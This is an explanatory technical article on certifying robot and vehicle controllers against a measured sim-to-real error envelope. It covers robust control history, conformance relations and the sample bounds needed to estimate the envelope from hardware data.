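# Carrying a safety guarantee from simulation to hardware by certifying against the worst model within a measured error envelope

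## What a safety proof in simulation says about the real machine

Engineers usually design the controller of a robot, vehicle or aircraft on a computer model before trying it on the real machine. They can sometimes prove that the controller never lets the modeled machine hit an obstacle or exceed a limit. But this proof applies only to the model, and every model of a physical machine has some error. One way to extend the proof to the hardware is to measure that error, then prove the controller safe for every machine that differs from the model by no more than the measured amount. The proof covers the real machine if it falls within that range. The idea comes from robust control, the branch of control engineering that treats model uncertainty as part of the design problem, and researchers now apply it to robot simulators and to models learned from data.

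### A robot in a corridor

The *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position, heading, speed and joint angles. The *input* is the command sent to the motors. A *feedback controller* (usually called a "policy" in robot learning) is a rule that reads the current state at every time step and computes the next input from it. A *simulator* is a program that takes a state and an input and computes the state one step later. It produces a whole run by repeating this step from each new state, with a new input from the controller each time. A *rollout* is a run of a candidate controller over many steps, in a simulator or on the machine. The *safety limit* separates the states the machine may occupy from those it must never enter. The *nominal model* is the set of equations or the simulator that the engineers use for the design.

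A robot driving down a corridor gives about the smallest useful example. Its state is a single number e, the offset from the centre line in metres, and the walls stand at plus and minus 0.5. At each step the controller steers back by a fifth of the offset, so the input is −0.2e and the nominal model predicts e(next) = e − 0.2e = 0.8e. From 0.3 m off centre the simulated robot moves to 0.24, then 0.192, then about 0.154, and so on towards the middle. The real robot does something slightly different, because a wheel slips or the floor tilts. Its offset obeys

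e(next) = 0.8e + d,

where d is at most 0.04 in size, that is, 4 cm to either side. The simulated robot plainly never touches a wall if it starts between them. Whether the real one can, should the 4 cm errors arrive in the most harmful order, is less obvious, and a few good-looking runs would not settle it.

### Two meanings of "sim-to-real gap"

The number d is the robot's *model error*, the real next state minus the predicted one, given the same current state and input. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists physical causes such as friction that varies with the surface, contacts that stick and slip, and parts that wear. It also lists batteries, which simulators rarely model. Their voltage sags under load, so the motors deliver less torque than the simulator assumes.

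People use "sim-to-real gap" for this error in one predicted step, and also for the difference in how a whole run turns out. Aljalbout and colleagues keep the two apart by name. Their "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, in dynamics and in sensing. Their "performance gap" is the difference between the score that a given policy earns in simulation and the score it earns in reality. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use the one-step meaning. For them the gap is a number Λ with

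Λ ≥ ‖observed next state − predicted next state‖

for every state and input in the range of interest. (A step here is a step of the model's clock. For their four-legged robot one model step lasts 0.1 seconds, during which the robot's own walking controller runs 100 times.)

A small one-step error can lead to a large difference in outcome. If the corridor robot does not steer, then e(next) = e + d, and the simulator predicts a straight run down the middle. If the real floor pushes the robot 4 cm to the left at every step, the one-step error never exceeds 4 cm, but after thirteen steps the robot is 0.52 m off centre and has hit the wall. With steering, the same floor and the same one-step error produce a different run. The difference in outcome therefore depends on the controller, while the one-step error at a given state and input depends only on the machine and the model. Engineers can therefore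 measure the one-step error before the controller exists, which makes the method possible.

Aljalbout and colleagues' formula for the dynamics part of the reality gap averages the error over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. A safety proof needs a bound on the error instead, because the average can be tiny while the error at some rare state is large enough to cause a crash.

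### The argument in four premises

The *error envelope* is the set meant to contain the model error. In the corridor example, it is the interval from −0.04 to 0.04. The *certification domain* is the region of states and inputs over which the engineers claim the envelope contains the error. The argument that a safety proof for the model also applies to the machine rests on four premises.

1. At every state and input in the certification domain, the real model error lies in the envelope.
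2. The controller keeps the nominal model within the safety limit for every sequence of errors that the envelope allows.
3. The machine's states and inputs stay in the certification domain throughout the run.
4. The machine in service behaves like the machine that the engineers measured.

The real machine's safety follows by induction over time steps. The *reachable tube* is the sequence of sets containing, for each step, every state the nominal model could reach under errors the envelope allows. The real machine starts inside the tube, provided the proof considered its starting state. Suppose it is still inside at step k. Its state and input lie in the domain and it behaves as the measured machine did, so the envelope allows its next error. Its next state is the model's prediction plus that error, and the tube at step k + 1 contains every such sum. The machine is therefore inside at step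 k + 1 and, by the same argument, at every later step. Since the controller is safe for every allowed error, the whole tube stays within the safety limit, and so the machine does too.

The proof is valid even if the simulator is crude and its errors are neither random nor independent of one another, as long as the envelope contains those errors. But a crude simulator needs a wide envelope, and fewer controllers can be certified against a wide one.

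Research on *conformance*, the relation between a model and a system that lets proofs about the model hold for the system, reaches the same conclusion by comparing the outputs each can reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) requires the model's reachable outputs to contain the real system's at every time step, and cites a theorem that this containment is both necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer. The newest work in this line, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026), applies this requirement to a car's brake system on a test bench, with a statistical guarantee rather than certainty that the model encloses the real behaviour.

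The premise that the machine stays in the domain can be checked one step at a time. Each step uses the envelope only at the current state and input, and the earlier steps have already shown that this state is in the domain. The reasoning is therefore not circular, even though the envelope holds only inside the domain and is used to show that the machine stays there. A computer can check much of this premise along with the safety limit. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a certifier that does so for a fixed sequence of inputs. It writes the real dynamics as the nominal model plus a residual, computes the tube, and issues a certificate only if the tube stays inside the certification domain and clear of the unsafe set. No such computation can check conditions that the state leaves out, such as a wet floor or a heavier load.

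### What breaks when a premise fails

Suppose the corridor robot's error can reach 0.12, but the engineers measured at most 0.04 because their tests happened to miss the larger errors. A steady push of 0.12 takes the robot from the centre to 0.12, then 0.216, then about 0.293, and past the wall on the ninth step. A proof for errors up to 0.04 is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports a case of this kind. It tests a controller for a small wheeled robot whose designers had bounded the model error as if the same state and input always led to the same next state. Reality was represented by Gazebo, a detailed simulator that adds random variation, and 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point ended in collisions.

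Finite data cannot prove this premise. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that one can check conformance on the samples at hand but cannot prove it in general. Huang and colleagues explain that the error can change between the measured points without altering any measurement, so a further assumption about how fast it varies has to come from outside the data. Every way of measuring an envelope adds an assumption to cover this gap.

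The requirement that the controller stay safe under *every* allowed error is also easy to weaken without noticing. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether the floor pushes the robot that does not steer 4 cm left or 4 cm right. The robot reaches a wall within thirteen steps only if all thirteen pushes go the same way, which happens about once in 4,096 runs. Five hundred simulated runs would most likely show no collision, but a floor with a constant tilt pushes the robot the same way at every step and drives it into the wall every time. Akella and colleagues test their controllers in simulation against errors drawn uniformly at random from the envelope. Their result concerns the probability of a safe run under that distribution of errors, which is useful but weaker than a *worst-case certificate*, a proof that also holds for the most harmful sequence of errors.

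The proof does not change when the robot leaves the domain, so nothing in it shows that the guarantee no longer applies. If the engineers took their corridor data only within 0.3 m of the centre line, the data do not support the figure of 0.04 at 0.4 m. Control theorists have long known that models have such a range and that it often goes unstated. In *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) remarked that a model approximates the system for inputs of limited size and rate of change, that the two may behave in grossly different ways outside this range, and that "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory" to make anyone write the range down. Recent work on learned models is more explicit. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) describe planners that keep the robot in a "trusted domain"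 around the training data, but add that scarce data often force robots to leave it for a while.

Machines also change after they are measured. The US military flight control specifications that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote call for stability margins to cover ageing, wear, manufacturing tolerances and faulty calibration during maintenance, as well as errors in the mathematical model. For the proof, a second robot from the same production line counts as a different machine until someone shows otherwise, and so does the same robot after a software update. Lützow and colleagues handle such changes by immediately enlarging the uncertainty set and then recalibrating it on new measurements.

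Of the four premises, only the one about the controller is purely mathematical. The others make claims about the physical world, which a proof on the model cannot establish, but engineers can watch for violations while the machine runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes software that derives runtime monitors from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitors are correct. The monitors check whether the real system still complies with the model. A monitor can trigger a fallback when a premise fails, but it cannot restore the premise.

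### What "without real-world rollouts" means

People often describe the method as working without real-world rollouts, meaning that they can certify a candidate controller without running it on the hardware. They still need measurements from the real machine to determine the error envelope.

Akella and colleagues state that their procedure needs no hardware tests apart from those that measure the gap. They worked with the four-legged robot and with the Robotarium, a laboratory of small mobile robots at Georgia Tech that outside researchers can operate remotely. For each measurement, they sent the robot to a random position with an ordinary waypoint controller, recorded its state, commanded a random input, and compared the resulting state with the model's prediction. They made 600 such comparisons for the Robotarium and 100 for the four-legged robot. They then tried at least ten sets of controllers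 for each machine in simulation, against the same measured gap, before running any finished controller on hardware. The certification did not depend on those later hardware runs, which were demonstrations.

The saving matters when a failed trial would be dangerous or expensive, and it grows with the number of controllers that use the same measurements. But taking the measurements also requires moving the machine, sometimes with random commands, so it needs its own precautions. A new controller may also reach states and apply inputs that the measurements barely covered, where the old data give little support for the envelope.

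### Origins in robust control

Robustness has always been the point of feedback (Doyle, 1996, *Robust and optimal control*), but its modern theory took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s. The leading design method before then was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which computes the controller with the lowest average cost for a linear model with random noise and assumes the model is correct. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, date the crisis to 1975. An LQG controller for a Trident submarine had made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and a design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft had also disappointed. Control theorists then asked what departures from the model an LQG controller is guaranteed to tolerate. Doyle (1978) replied in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, whose entire abstract reads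 "There are none." In 1981 George Zames introduced H-infinity methods, partly to make uncertainty about the machine central to the theory. These methods rate a control system by the largest factor by which it can amplify any disturbance. The structured singular value, a measure of tolerance to errors in several components at once, got its name in 1982, and by 1989 Doyle and three co-authors had published formulas for H-infinity controllers that were nearly as simple as those of LQG. Designing for the worst case was partly a compromise. Doyle conceded that designing against adversarial noise would seem misguided if it didn't let engineers treat noise and model error with the same mathematics.

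## Sets of model errors and the properties they carry over

The corridor robot's error envelope was an interval because its state was a single number. For a machine with several state variables, engineers have to choose the shape of the set. Whatever shape they choose, a set large enough to contain the real errors also contains errors the machine never makes, and a worst-case certificate has to hold for those too. In *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) describe the extreme case of a model that permits all kinds of behaviour. Such a model agrees with most observations, but anything proved with it is too conservative to be of much use.

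### Four forms of error set

The simplest envelope is a ball of one fixed size. Its radius is the gap Λ of Akella and colleagues, and it surrounds the predicted next state whatever the current state and input:

next state = f(x, u) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ Λ.

Here f is the nominal model and ‖d‖ is the length of the error vector. One number describes the whole envelope, so it must be large enough for the state with the largest error. A wheeled robot may slip most when it turns at full speed, but the ball allows the same slip when the robot is parked. The ball is also equally wide in every direction. Suppose a robot's position error reaches 4 cm to either side but only 1 cm forward or backward. The real errors lie in a rectangle of 16 square centimetres, while the smallest disc containing that rectangle covers about 53. If the state includes the heading, the length also combines metres with radians,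 so it depends on how the engineers weight them.

A more refined envelope varies with the state and the input. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, give each state variable i its own bound:

|real next xᵢ − predicted next xᵢ| ≤ γᵢ(x, u).

The bound can now be small when the robot is parked and large when it is turning. The example robot has mecanum wheels, which let it roll in any direction, and moves in an arena of 3 by 3 metres. The simulator Gazebo stood in for the real robot. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) also builds a gap function from a detailed simulator, and makes the step to real hardware only if the simulator closely resembles reality.

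This envelope also overestimates the error. Separate bounds for the two directions form a rectangle, whose corners combine the largest error in both directions even if the two never occur together. The bound must also hold between the sampled points, so Sangeerth and Jagtap add a constant to the fitted function everywhere. With the values they report, the constant is about 0.2 m, while the fitted bound never exceeds 0.11 m and the robot moves at most 0.3 m along either axis in one time step.

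The later, stochastic version by Sangeerth and colleagues bounds only the *average* next state over the simulator's random variation. If the floor pushes the corridor robot 12 cm left or right with equal probability, the average error is zero, and an envelope of zero width would satisfy the definition. Engineers who use this function must therefore bound the scatter around the average separately.

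Sometimes engineers know which physical quantity they are unsure of, and can put the uncertainty there:

next state = f(x, u, θ), with a ≤ θ ≤ b.

In *Robust Stability Analysis of an Uncertain Aircraft Model with Scalar Parametric Uncertainty*, Aslam, Shoaib and colleagues (2021) model uncertainty in the centre of gravity of a 12.5-tonne combat aircraft. Moving the centre of gravity changes only one of the model's four equations, the one for pitching motion, and all the affected coefficients change in proportion to the distance moved. A ball of model errors around the same equations would allow errors in all four, including the equation that sets the rate of change of the pitch angle equal to the pitch rate, which is close to a definition.

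A parameter interval is a tight set when a single parameter causes the error, but it becomes looser with several parameters. For example, extra payload usually raises a drone's mass and moment of inertia together, but separate intervals for the two also include a heavy drone with low inertia. The interval also misses any error that no parameter value can produce, such as the effect of a bending wing in a model that treats the aircraft as rigid.

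A bending wing, a slow motor and a delayed radio link all have memory: the next state depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. For linear models, engineers bound the effect of such *unmodelled dynamics* by frequency. They write the machine's response to a sinusoidal input of frequency ω as

G_real(ω) = G(ω) · (1 + E(ω)), with |E(ω)| ≤ W(ω),

where G is the model's response, E the relative error and W a curve that the engineers choose. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) adds the error to the model's response instead of multiplying, and describes what it may contain: higher-order dynamics that engineers do not know, know poorly, or ignore on purpose to save computation. A delay of 0.1 seconds in the steering shows why the bound should depend on frequency. A command that swings once every ten seconds arrives with an error of about 6%. A command that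 swings five times a second arrives half a period late, and so exactly reversed, which makes the error twice as large as the command.

The curve W limits the size of the error and leaves its timing free. A delay never amplifies a signal, but a set built this way around a delay contains systems that do. *A New Parametric Uncertainty Approach to Systems with Time-Varying Delay* (2026) gives a striking example of what a loose description costs. In the system

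dx/dt = −x(t − τ)

x moves back towards zero on the basis of a reading that is τ seconds old. It is stable for every delay below π/2, or about 1.57 seconds. Yet the small-gain theorem, which proves a feedback loop stable if signals shrink on their way round it, cannot prove stability for any delay at all when the only known fact about the delay is that it never amplifies. That fact is equally true of a component that reverses the sign of x, and with such a component x would run away from zero. A bound shaped by frequency does better. The relative error of a delay is at most ωτ, and with this curve the same theorem proves stability for every delay below one second, still well short of 1.57.

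### Fixed errors and fresh errors

A wrong parameter and a gust of wind can cause the same error in one step, but over a whole run they behave differently. The parameter is wrong by the same amount throughout, so θ is one unknown number between a and b. A disturbance can take a new value θₖ between a and b at every step k. The set of varying errors includes the fixed ones, since a disturbance might repeat the same value at every step. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, prove for linear systems that every state reachable under a constant disturbance is also reachable under a varying one. A certificate against varying errors therefore also covers fixed ones, but the reverse is not true.

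For the corridor robot with its gentle steering, the distinction makes no difference to the final bound, because the most harmful sequence of errors is a steady push to one side. But suppose the controller overcorrects, so that the nominal model is e(next) = −0.8e and the simulated robot crosses the centre line at every step. A steady push of 12 cm moves the robot from the centre to 0.12 m, then 0.024, then about 0.10, and it settles near 0.067 without ever going beyond 0.12. If the push keeps its size but changes direction at every step, the robot goes to 0.12, −0.216 and about 0.293, and passes a wall on the ninth step. An engineer can therefore certify this controller knowing that the error comes from a constant tilt, but not knowing only that each error lies within 12 cm.

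A varying parameter can destabilise a machine that is stable at every fixed value of that parameter. Friction slowly brings a playground swing of any fixed length to rest, but a rider who stands and squats in the right rhythm changes the swing's effective length and drives it higher. A certificate for arbitrarily varying parameters must rule out this kind of pumping, even if nothing in the machine could cause it.

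Aslam and colleagues show the effect on their aircraft. With a constant error, the aircraft is stable if the centre of gravity lies between 0.513 m behind and 16.35 m ahead of its assumed position. A forward shift generally improves stability, and the forward limit has no practical meaning because it is nearly three times the wing's mean front-to-back width. Of the tests they compare, small-gain analysis allows the parameter to vary arbitrarily and gives the most conservative range. The Popov criterion requires the parameter to be constant and gives a significantly less conservative range. Burning fuel moves the centre of gravity slowly, and nothing obvious would move it back and forth many times a second.

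Real parameters often drift, as friction does when a joint warms up. A set can allow for this by limiting how fast the parameter changes as well as its range. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) uses

θ(next) ∈ Θ ∩ (θ ⊕ Ω),

which requires the next value to lie in the overall range Θ and also within a small box Ω around the current value. If the box shrinks to a point, the parameter is constant. If it is large enough to span Θ from any starting value, the parameter is free to change completely at each step. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) sets a similar limit for a robot arm on a servicing satellite, where one of the uncertain parameters describes the position of the gripper's grasp. The mathematical difference between fixed and fresh is one of memory. *MHE in Output Feedback Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems via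 IQCs* (2025) describes a fixed parameter by inequalities on signals that have passed through a filter, and obtains the version for a varying parameter by choosing a filter that remembers nothing.

Engineers may still treat a fixed error as a fresh one, which can change at every step, because they can then keep the nominal model as it is. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) do so in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, for a simulated pendulum that is 5% longer than the one-metre pendulum in the model. Their identification method, ConfID, enlarges the uncertainty sets until they cover the measurements, without correcting the modelled length. Gravity gives the longer pendulum about 5% less angular acceleration towards the bottom, so the error is about 0.14 radians per second squared at an angle of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) and zero at the bottom.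 An interval of ±0.14 at every step also allows a pull that is too strong, an error at the bottom, and an error that changes sign from step to step, none of which the extra length can cause. Engineers could learn the true length from a few swings, but the interval for fresh errors does not narrow, even after an hour of operation.

The opposite mistake can usually be detected from the data. Some identification methods look for all the fixed parameter values that agree with every measurement. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that these methods often find none on real robot arms, so engineers must increase the assumed disturbances by hand.

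### Three conformance relations

Lützow and colleagues define three conformance relations between the real system T and the model M. Each is stronger than the one before, and each lets different proofs carry over from the model to the machine. The *output* yₖ is what the engineers observe at step k, such as the angle of a pendulum. A *trace* is the sequence of outputs over a whole run. A *test case* consists of a planned starting state and input sequence, and because of the errors, one test case can produce many different traces.

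*Reachset conformance*, the containment that Lützow and Althoff require, compares the outputs one step at a time. If Yₖ is the set of outputs a system can reach at step k, then

Yₖ(T) ⊆ Yₖ(M) for every step k and every test case.

*Trace conformance* compares whole runs:

output traces of T ⊆ output traces of M, for every test case.

*Simulation conformance* requires the same of joint traces, which record the full state along with the output:

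joint traces of T ⊆ joint traces of M, for every test case.

The word "simulation" comes from computer science, where one system simulates another if it can match every step the other takes. It does not refer to running a simulator.

Rausch and Oehlerking show that the definitions of reachset and trace conformance differ only in the order of two conditions. Under reachset conformance, at each step of any trace of the real machine, some model trace agrees with it, but this may be a different model trace each time. Trace conformance requires a single model trace to agree with the real one at every step.

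Lützow and colleagues illustrate the gap with a pendulum that hangs at rest with no planned torque. Its equations are

angle(next) = angle + Δt · velocity + w

velocity(next) = velocity − Δt · (g/l) · sin(angle),

where Δt is the length of a step, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the pendulum's length and w a disturbance. The only disturbance comes in the very first step and equals either a or −a. At step 1 the angle is therefore a or −a. The velocity is still zero, because the pendulum started at the bottom, where gravity does not pull it sideways. With zero velocity and no new disturbance, the angle at step 2 is the same as at step 1. The sets of reachable angles are {−a, a} at step 1 and {−a, a} at step 2. Combining them freely gives four sequences, but only (a, a) and (−a, −a) can occur. The sequence (a, −a) would need the disturbance to be both a and −a.

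Suppose the real machine is a faulty device that jumps from a to −a. The pendulum model is still reachset-conformant to it over these two steps, since each angle lies in the right set. A proof on the model that the angle never exceeds a in magnitude therefore also holds for the device. But the model also satisfies "the angle does not change between steps 1 and 2", which is false for the device. Checking trace conformance would have revealed the mismatch, because the model cannot produce the sequence (a, −a).

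Reachset conformance thus carries over safety in the narrow sense that the machine can never reach an output the model can never reach. It also carries over statements in reachset temporal logic, a language for describing how the reachable sets develop over time. For the corridor robot, "it never touches a wall" transfers. "Whenever it drifts past 0.3 m, it returns within ten steps" does not, because it concerns the order of events within one run. That statement needs trace conformance, which carries over linear temporal logic, the standard language for such claims about outputs. Simulation conformance also carries over statements about states that are not outputs. For example, if the model tracks the motor's temperature but outputs only the robot's position, a proof that the motor never overheats needs this relation. According to the survey in Rausch and Oehlerking's report, simulation relations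 also preserve part of branching-time logic, whose statements concern the futures still open at a given moment. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) also covers this topic.

The survey finds that the three relations coincide for a deterministic system with a single starting state. (It uses a more general definition of simulation that can pair each machine state with a different model state.) The distinctions matter here because an error envelope makes the nominal model nondeterministic.

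An envelope of one-step errors corresponds to the strongest relation, simulation conformance. Lützow and colleagues point out that a model that can reach the measured next state can restart from there, so engineers can check simulation conformance one transition at a time. If the envelope contains every one-step error, the model can reproduce the machine's entire run, state by state. The check requires measurements of the full state, and in their simulated examples the models identified for simulation conformance had larger reachable sets than the others. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses the weaker reachset conformance on the grounds that trace and simulation relations are harder to achieve on robots with disturbances and sensor noise. Reachset conformance is sufficient for collision avoidance.

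When engineers test reachset conformance, their software usually computes a reachable set somewhat larger than the exact one. Lützow and Althoff note that if the measurements were checked against this larger set, the later safety proof must use the same algorithm or one that computes a still larger set. A more precise algorithm could leave out states that the machine reached.

Approximate relations let the model's output differ from the machine's by up to ε, so engineers must prove a stricter version of the property on the model. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) designs a safety controller this way, first for a simplified system with a modified specification and then for the full system. With ε = 5 cm, the corridor robot would have to stay within 0.45 m in the model to guarantee that it stays within 0.5 m in reality. Some relations also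 allow a shift in time. Rausch and Oehlerking explain that if the outputs may differ by ε and their timing by τ, a proof that the model's speed exceeds 10 between times 1 and 3 shows only that the real speed exceeds 10 − ε between 1 + τ and 3 − τ.

### When the model has fewer variables than the machine

The definitions so far assume that model and machine have the same state variables. Often they do not. Akella and colleagues represent a four-legged robot by a *unicycle*, a point with a heading that can drive forward and turn. Its state is two position coordinates and an angle, and its inputs are a forward speed and a turning rate. The real robot also has leg joints, a body height, a tilt and the velocities of all these parts. Two maps connect the descriptions:

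Mₓ: machine state → model state

Mᵤ: (model input, machine state) → machine input.

Mₓ keeps the position and heading and discards everything else. Mᵤ is the robot's own walking controller, which turns a commanded speed and turning rate into motor commands. The model error then becomes

Mₓ(machine state after one model step) − f(Mₓ(machine state now), model input).

The envelope must contain this error for every machine state whose projection lies in the model's domain. The safety argument from one step to the next then applies to the projected state as before. But the envelope now describes the robot together with its walking controller, so replacing that controller requires new measurements.

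Discarding variables also widens the envelope. Suppose the robot receives a stop command. If it is already standing still, it stays where it is, as the unicycle model predicts. If it is walking at 0.5 m/s and brakes evenly over the model's 0.1-second step, it travels another 2.5 cm. The unicycle's position, heading and input are the same in both cases, so the envelope must cover both errors. The envelope also allows the 2.5 cm error at every later step, although a robot that has stopped cannot repeat it.

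The reduced model cannot express some safety statements. Let B be the set of machine states to avoid. The model can exactly express "stay out of B" only if any two machine states with the same projection are either both in B or both outside it. "Keep the centre of the body out of this area" meets this condition. "Do not fall over" does not, because an upright robot and a fallen one can have the same position and heading, and the unicycle model cannot then distinguish them. Limits on joint torque and a rule against stepping into a hole fail for the same reason.

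Engineers can sometimes use a stricter property that the model can express, one that forbids every model state that could correspond to a machine state in B. For example, to keep the robot's whole body away from a wall, they can thicken the wall in the model by the greatest distance any part of the robot extends from its centre. Applied to falling, this approach forbids every model state, because the robot could fall at any position. A proven guarantee about avoiding obstacles doesn't cover falling either, since a robot that has fallen and lies still in open space satisfies it.

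The reduced model also omits the robot's motion between time steps. At 1 m/s the robot covers 10 cm between two model states, enough to clip a corner and be clear of it by the next state. A proof that covers only the model's states does not rule out that collision, so the engineers must either bound the motion between states or thicken the obstacles further.

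## Measuring the error envelope from data

Engineers measure the model error by bringing the machine to some state, applying an input, and subtracting the model's prediction from the next state they observe. The result includes any sensor noise. Repeated measurements give the error at only finitely many states and inputs, but the envelope must also hold at all the others. To extend the envelope to these, some methods assume that the states and inputs the machine later encounters will be drawn from the same distribution as the measured ones. Others assume that the error cannot change much between neighbouring states.

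### The largest error in N samples

Akella and colleagues draw N pairs of state and input independently from one fixed probability distribution, measure the size of the error at each, and take the largest as the radius Λ of their ball. A new error may still be larger. The ball's *coverage* is the probability that a new error from the same distribution falls inside it. Since the samples are random, an unlucky set may contain only small errors and give a ball with poor coverage. The *confidence* is the probability, over the draw of the samples, that the coverage is at least as high as the engineers claim.

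Suppose they want to claim a coverage of at least 1 − ε. Let q be the error size that a new error exceeds with probability ε. If even one of the N samples is as large as q, then Λ is at least q, and a new error exceeds Λ with probability at most ε. The claim can therefore fail only if all N samples fall below q. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, and the samples are independent, so all of them do so with probability (1 − ε)^N. Hence

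coverage ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the number of state variables or the quality of the model. Akella and colleagues obtain the formula from *scenario optimisation*, a theory about optimisation problems with too many constraints to list. Such a problem is solved using a random sample of its constraints, and the theory bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint drawn at random. Here the only unknown is the radius, and each measurement adds the constraint that the radius be at least the measured error.

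With 600 samples and ε = 0.005, (1 − ε)^N is 0.995^600, or about 0.049. The ball therefore has at least 99.5% coverage with 95% confidence, as Akella and colleagues state for the Robotarium (598 samples would have been enough). Their 100 samples for the four-legged robot give 97% coverage at the same confidence, since 0.97^100 is about 0.048. Raising confidence takes far fewer extra samples than raising coverage. Reducing the chance that coverage falls below 99.5% from one in twenty to one in a million takes about 2,760 samples, fewer than five times as many. Reducing the miss rate tenfold, from 0.5% to 0.05%, at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

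A single wild measurement sets the radius, so engineers may want to ignore the r largest errors, with r fixed in advance. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, gives the exact price. The confidence becomes

1 − Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to r,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. For r = 0 this is the earlier formula. Ignoring one measurement raises the number of samples needed for 99.5% coverage at 95% confidence from 598 to 947.

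The main assumption is that samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This is hard to satisfy on a physical robot, because each measurement starts where the last one ended. Akella and colleagues compare the four-legged robot with the model a tenth of a second into each random command, but let the command run for a full second. They argue that the robot has then moved far enough for the next sample to be effectively independent. They expect sampling schemes to differ between robots and leave most of that design work to the future.

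Coverage is also an average over the sampling distribution, and the machine may encounter a different distribution in use. For example, a slippery patch might take up 0.4% of the floor and cause larger errors than anywhere else. Six hundred measurements at random positions would have about a 9% chance of missing the patch. If they did, the ball would still cover 99.6% of new errors, so the claim of 99.5% coverage would be true. But a controller whose route crosses the patch would encounter an error outside the ball on every run.

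### From one step to a whole run

The 99.5% coverage applies to a single step, but the proof that the machine stays in the reachable tube requires the envelope to contain the error at every step. Akella and colleagues verify their controllers in simulation on runs of up to 200 steps. Even if each step of such a run draws its state and input from the same distribution as the measurements, it has a 0.5% chance of an error outside the envelope. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For 200 steps, the sum is 200 × 0.005 = 1, so the bound only guarantees that the chance of an error outside the envelope during the run is at most 100%.

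The chance that a whole run stays inside the envelope depends on how the errors within it are correlated. If they are independent, all 200 stay inside with probability 0.995^200, or about 37%. If the bad steps all fall in the same few runs, 99.5% of runs could be free of them. If the bad steps are spread so evenly that every run has exactly one, no run stays inside. All three cases have the same one-step coverage, so measurements of single steps cannot distinguish them.

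To guarantee 99% for the whole run by the union bound, engineers must reduce the miss rate per step to 0.01/200, or 0.00005. At 95% confidence this takes

N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99995) ≈ 59,900

samples, a hundred times as many as Akella and colleagues took. If each measurement takes ten seconds, 600 of them fit into an hour and forty minutes, and 60,000 take a week of continuous operation. The union bound is not to blame for the number. Engineers who could prove that the steps are independent would still need about 59,600.

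Engineers might instead treat a whole run as one sample and record its largest error. The formula then applies to runs, and 299 of them give 99% coverage at 95% confidence, regardless of how the errors within a run depend on one another. But 299 runs of 200 steps contain 59,800 steps, about as much data as sampling steps individually, although the robot may collect it faster because it doesn't have to drive to a new random position before each step. The bigger problem is that the sampled runs must come from the same distribution as the later ones. The states in a run depend on the controller, so engineers would have to run the candidate controller on the hardware before certifying it, which the method was meant to avoid.

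If an error falls outside the envelope, the proof stops applying from that step on, though the machine won't necessarily crash. Akella and colleagues prove the one-step statement and do not extend it to whole runs. They conclude only that a controller with a high probability of safe behaviour in the uncertain simulator "should likely" have a high probability of it on the hardware too.

When engineers use a different envelope at each step, they must sum the miss rates across the steps, and separately sum the chances of an unlucky draw. Calafiore proves this rule for any collection of envelopes, even if they are not independent. The rule lets engineers divide the total risk unequally, for example by allowing a smaller miss rate at steps where the robot passes close to an obstacle.

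### A grid joined by a Lipschitz bound

The safety argument requires an envelope that holds at every state and input in the domain, which a random sample cannot guarantee. Engineers can get one without relying on probability if they know a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how fast the error can change from one state to the next. Suppose they measure the corridor robot's error at offsets 10 cm apart and never find more than 3 cm, and they know that the error changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre of offset. Every offset lies within 5 cm of a measured one, so the error is at most 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 cm everywhere.

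The simulation-gap functions, the state-dependent envelopes of *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* and its successors, extend this idea to several variables. Engineers lay a grid over the states so that every state lies within a distance h of a grid point, and they allow only a finite list of inputs. At every grid point and input they compare the next state in the simulator with the next state in the mathematical model. For each state variable they then choose a form for the bound, such as

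γ(x, u) = q₁ · x₁² + q₂ · x₁x₂ + q₃ · u + q₄,

and let a computer find the coefficients q that make the number η as small as possible, subject to

γ(x, u) ≤ η and |simulator − model| ≤ γ(x, u) at every grid point.

The coefficients enter these conditions linearly, so this is a linear program, which computers solve reliably even with very many constraints. The solution bounds the error at the grid points. Between them, the error may be up to L₁ · h higher than at the nearest grid point, and the fitted function γ may be up to L₂ · h lower, where L₁ and L₂ are their respective Lipschitz bounds. The envelope for all states is therefore γ(x, u) + (L₁ + L₂) · h.

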